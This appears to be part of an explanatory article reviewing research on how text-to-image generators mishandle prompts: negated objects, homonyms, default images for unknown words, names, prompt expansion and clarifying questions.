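Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*, measured how often image generators draw something that a prompt mentions but that shouldn't be visible. Each of their 698 prompts negates the object, has a character imagine it, uses it in a comparison, or hides it from view. For "His vest is as green as a cucumber", one model drew an actual cucumber. The eight generators they tested made such errors in 41% to 73% of pictures. When the researchers replaced the word with a blank, the object appeared in at most 9%, so the word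 itself caused most of the errors.

The rates are high partly because the researchers kept most of the prompts only if a generator had already failed on them. They therefore also tested 397 prompts written by real users and selected by wording alone. On these, the error rate was 28% for comparisons, 51% for imagined things, 60% for negations and 80% for hidden things.

On the main set's simple negations, the three commercial systems failed at most 12% of the time, while the five open models failed 34% to 64% of the time. In three of the open models, the word for the unwanted object received 83% to 90% as much attention as it did in a prompt that asked for the object. Words such as "no" and "like" received less attention than ordinary words. The organizer will therefore probably get better results by adding things that belong in the picture than by listing things that don't.

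### Two meanings in one picture

The sum also depends on each picture having one referent, but image generators sometimes draw two meanings of a word in the same picture. In *Un-Doubling Diffusion*, Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues (2025) prompted 11 image generators with 171 homonyms, one word at a time. They made 50 pictures per word with each model and had crowdworkers mark which meanings the pictures showed.

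The share of pictures showing two or more meanings ranged from 2.9% for CogView 4 to 7.0% for Playground 2.5. CogView 4's low rate is less impressive because a quarter of its pictures showed none of the listed meanings. Across all the models, the rate was 59.5% for "heel" and 57.4% for "diamond", but zero for many other words. These judgments are difficult, and the workers couldn't agree on about one picture in ten.

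Names displaced the ordinary meanings of some words. "Stitch" produced the cartoon character Stitch in 63.6% of pictures and a sewing stitch in 18.0%. "Jack" produced a person or animal called Jack in 95.6%, and never a plug. For "bat", 87.3% of pictures showed the animal and 38.5% showed Batman, so at least a quarter showed both. None showed a baseball bat.

Few people type a single word and expect a particular picture, so these rates say more about the models' tendencies than about everyday use.

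### When the model knows no referent

An image generator produces a picture even when it has learned nothing about the words in the prompt. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2026) found that Midjourney often responds to unfamiliar words with one of a few stock pictures, which they call default images. They tried 130 prompts, including invented names such as "Kirk Kirkson", misspelled words, web addresses, and Finnish and Tagalog words. Ten pictures recurred across unrelated prompts, including a portrait of a woman with a bird in place of a hat.

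The researchers had fixed the seed, the number that determines the starting noise. With other seeds, the pictures changed but kept some of the same motifs. Default images mostly disappeared when the unknown word was part of a longer prompt, because the familiar words then determined the picture. This is probably why Alper and colleagues, whose prompts included the words "a picture of the person", got ordinary portraits for invented names.

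Simonen and colleagues looked for default images in real use by collecting 757,728 Midjourney pictures made from prompts of at most 25 characters. They searched for groups of similar pictures whose prompts had little in common, and about 4.8% of the pictures belonged to such groups. They warn that this figure does not estimate how common default images are on Midjourney, because they excluded longer prompts and the result depends on their settings.

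Forty-eight people then rated how satisfied they were with four pictures, given the prompt, from 1 (strongly dissatisfied) to 7 (strongly satisfied). The researchers had secretly replaced part of the prompt with an invented word before generating two of the pictures.

| Picture | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Invented word used instead of "raven" | 4.9 |
| Invented word used instead of "leaves and flowers" | 2.6 |
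| Made from the prompt as shown | 4.6 |
| Default image for an unknown prompt | 2.4 |

The picture made without the word "raven" scored slightly higher than the one made from its true prompt. The first picture looked almost as if a raven could be in it, so many participants may not have noticed the problem. Because there was only one picture of each kind, the scores also reflect how much people liked those particular pictures. Still, the result suggests that users can be satisfied with a picture even when the model ignores part of their request.

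### How often prompts contain a famous title

How much these problems matter depends on what people type. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic searched DiffusionDB, a large collection of real users' prompts, for the 767 titles in their study of cultural references. The titles appeared in about 6% of the prompts, which the researchers take as a sign that people commonly refer to cultural works when generating images.

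A matching title doesn't prove that the user meant the work. Someone who types "the kiss" may want a couple at a wedding. Most of the titles consist of ordinary words, which makes chance matches more likely. But the list covers only 767 works and leaves out titles such as "Mona Lisa". The 6% could therefore be too high for these works but too low for cultural references in general. To find out, someone would have to read each full prompt or ask the person who wrote it.

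### Names and descriptions

Names are short and often exactly what the user means. Most people who type "Jodie Foster" presumably want Jodie Foster, and those two words convey her face, which a paragraph of description could not.

In an experiment on clarifying questions, *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) asked 76 people to write prompts that would reproduce photographs. The participants' first prompts had a median length of 74 words. Although they could look at the photograph the whole time, they left out enough for follow-up questions to improve the result. If a picture's main subject has a name that the model recognizes, the name can replace many of those words.

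Describing a subject works better than naming it when the model hasn't learned the name or links it to someone else. For example, the Tagalog word "pagpag" refers to a dish made from scavenged leftovers, but Midjourney may respond to it with a default image, such as a woman with a cloud over her face. A description of the food would at least use words the model has learned.

The model has to fill in whatever a description leaves out, and the description's words have associations too. They can evoke a famous character, as "videogame, plumber" does, or add a cucumber to the picture. For the organizer, a name with one or two details may be the best compromise, since the name narrows the choice to a few people and the details help to choose among them.

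### Rewriting the training captions

A developer can also reduce unwanted associations before training by having another model write fuller captions. If a caption mentions an actress's gown as well as her name, the model trained on it is less likely to link the gown to the name. The captioning model then has to identify who and what is in each picture, and its mistakes become part of the training data.

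Training on long captions can also make short prompts harder for a model to interpret, because a three-word prompt looks unlike anything in that training. Kaskov and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 report on DALL·E 3 and later papers as evidence that training on long machine-written captions improves a model's scores but makes it less reliable when the prompt has only a few words.

Their own results show no simple penalty. Two of the model families they tested come from papers they cite on this point. Given a single word, PixArt Sigma showed none of the word's listed meanings in 25.6% of pictures, compared with 7.4% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the captions.

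### Letting a language model expand the prompt

Many services use a language model to lengthen short prompts automatically, which suits a generator trained on long captions. If a word in the prompt is ambiguous, the language model has to choose a meaning. When Kaskov and colleagues asked one to expand "bass", it described a fish leaping out of a lake at sunrise, but a user who typed "bass" might have wanted a guitar.

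In a test on PixArt Alpha with all 171 homonyms, prompt expansion raised the share of pictures that showed at least one of the word's meanings from about 70% to 89%. It hardly reduced double meanings, which fell from 5.5% to 5.0% by human judgment, though an automatic judge reported a much larger drop, from 9.6% to 5.7%. For some words, expanded prompts still produced mixed pictures most of the time. With "cape", 84% of pictures showed two or more meanings.

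A second experiment measured whether the picture showed the meaning the user intended. Many image generators need their prompts translated into English, and translation can create an ambiguity that wasn't in the original. The Russian word for a romantic meeting, for example, becomes "date", which is also a fruit. For 37 meanings of this kind, Playground 2.5 drew the wrong meaning 50% of the time. When a language model expanded the Russian prompt before translation, the error rate fell to 22%.

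Expansion worked well here because the language model had information the image generator would never receive. The Russian word is unambiguous, so the language model could write its meaning into the scene before translation removed it. With the English word "bass", the language model had no more information about the user's intention than the image generator did.

Expansion can also reduce the unwanted objects that Huang and colleagues studied. They compared two rewriting systems on five open image models. For prompts with negations, imagined things and comparisons, Ideogram's system removed 58% of the errors and Qwen's removed 21%. Most of the gain came from leaving out the word for the unwanted object. Ideogram's system dropped it from 55% of the prompts with comparisons. Qwen's dropped it from 15% and tended to state that the object was absent, which helped little because the word still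 reached the image model. On negations, Qwen's rewriting raised the error rate of its own image model from 64% to 81%.

A rewriter that drops words can also drop something the user wanted, and the user may never find out. Ideogram returns the rewritten prompt, but according to Huang and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-Image and Google's Nano Banana do not.

Common tests of prompt rewriting may not reveal a wrong guess either. *Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards* (2025) checks whether a rewritten prompt removes or contradicts anything in the original, and it accepts added visual details that are compatible with the original style. A rewriter that gave every "Michael Jordan" a basketball jersey would pass this check. For very short prompts, *Draw and Tell* (2026) uses a judge that rewards "sensible and rich choices" about whatever the prompt leaves open. In its example for the prompt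 "water", a splashing droplet scored 8 and a plain rippled surface scored 6, although a designer who needed a background texture might have preferred the ripples.

A language model may correctly guess few of the details a person leaves out of a prompt. Pranav M R and colleagues took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid some of the details and had a small model, Qwen3-8B, write full image descriptions from the rest. Without asking any questions, the original and specially trained versions recovered only 14% to 18% of the hidden details. A larger model might do better, but many of the details, such as the color of a particular car, can't be inferred from the rest of the request.

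### Asking the user

A system that can't infer a detail could ask about it. In *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty*, Hahn, Zeng and colleagues (2024) built three assistants that ask before drawing. Each turns the prompt into a "belief graph", which lists the things that might appear in the picture, with probabilities for their presence and properties. For a homemade breakfast, the graph might give a 9% chance that the food is American and a 35% chance that there is a fork. The graph also includes a rating of each item's importance, so that an assistant can ask about the cuisine before the wood of the table. The user can answer questions or edit the graph.

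The researchers tested the assistants on simulated users, each with a target picture in mind. After 15 questions, the best assistant's pictures matched a detailed description of the target much better than pictures made from the short prompt alone. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score rose from 0.30 to 0.78 on one set of pictures, from 0.37 to 0.66 on another and from 0.35 to 0.96 on a third.

Human judgments were less decisive. Hahn and colleagues report that people preferred an assistant's picture in more than 80% of cases. But three of the four pictures in each ranking came from assistants, so random choices would have favored an assistant 75% of the time. The picture made without questions came first for content in 13% to 22% of cases, against the 25% expected by chance. The assistants' advantage was clearer for style, where the picture made without questions came first in only 3% to 16%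 of cases.

Fifteen questions are also a lot to answer for one picture. Pranav M R and colleagues therefore treat each question as something with a measurable value:

value of a question = E[best expected result after the answer] − best expected result now

The E averages over the possible answers. In the invented example about Michael Jordan, suppose drawing the right man is worth 1 and drawing the wrong one is worth 0. With the name alone, drawing the player is right 90% of the time, so asking "Which Michael Jordan?" is worth 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. After the first added detail, the best guess is right only 60% of the time, so the question is worth 0.4.

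The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to ask valuable questions by rewarding it for recovering hidden details from a simulated user. When it could ask as many questions as there were hidden details, it recovered 28% of them before this training and 78% after. The participants with photographs then used both versions and could stop answering whenever they liked. With the trained version, they answered an average of 2.8 questions instead of 4.9 and finished each picture about a minute and a half sooner. However, its questions and their answers were longer, so they read and wrote more words in total.

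The trained version's pictures also ended up slightly closer to the photographs. Its questions increased the similarity by 0.016 on average, compared with 0.009 for the untrained version, on a scale where identical pictures score 1. Unlike most people who generate images, the participants had an exact target in front of them.

The value of a clarifying question also depends on the probability the model assigns to each possible meaning. If the model assigned a 99% probability to "Michael Jordan" meaning the player, it would calculate the value of asking as only 0.01, and an assistant designed to save the user's time would skip the question. The organizer would then get the wrong man. Simonen and colleagues suggest asking for clarification when a prompt contains unfamiliar words, which would help with "Kirk Kirkson" but not with a famous name that the user means in another sense.

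Some users can't put what they want into words. In *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026) let people choose between pictures instead. Someone who asks for a hiking app's icon might see mountains, boots, backpacks and trails, and pick one. In a study, 128 people working on their own ideas rated the final pictures 19.8% closer to what they intended than pictures from prompts they wrote themselves, and reported no extra workload.

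Some participants also discovered preferences they hadn't been able to express at first, so the system was helping them form an intention as well as finding out what it was. A language model proposes the features the user chooses between, so its associations can still influence the result, though the user can see the options and reject them.
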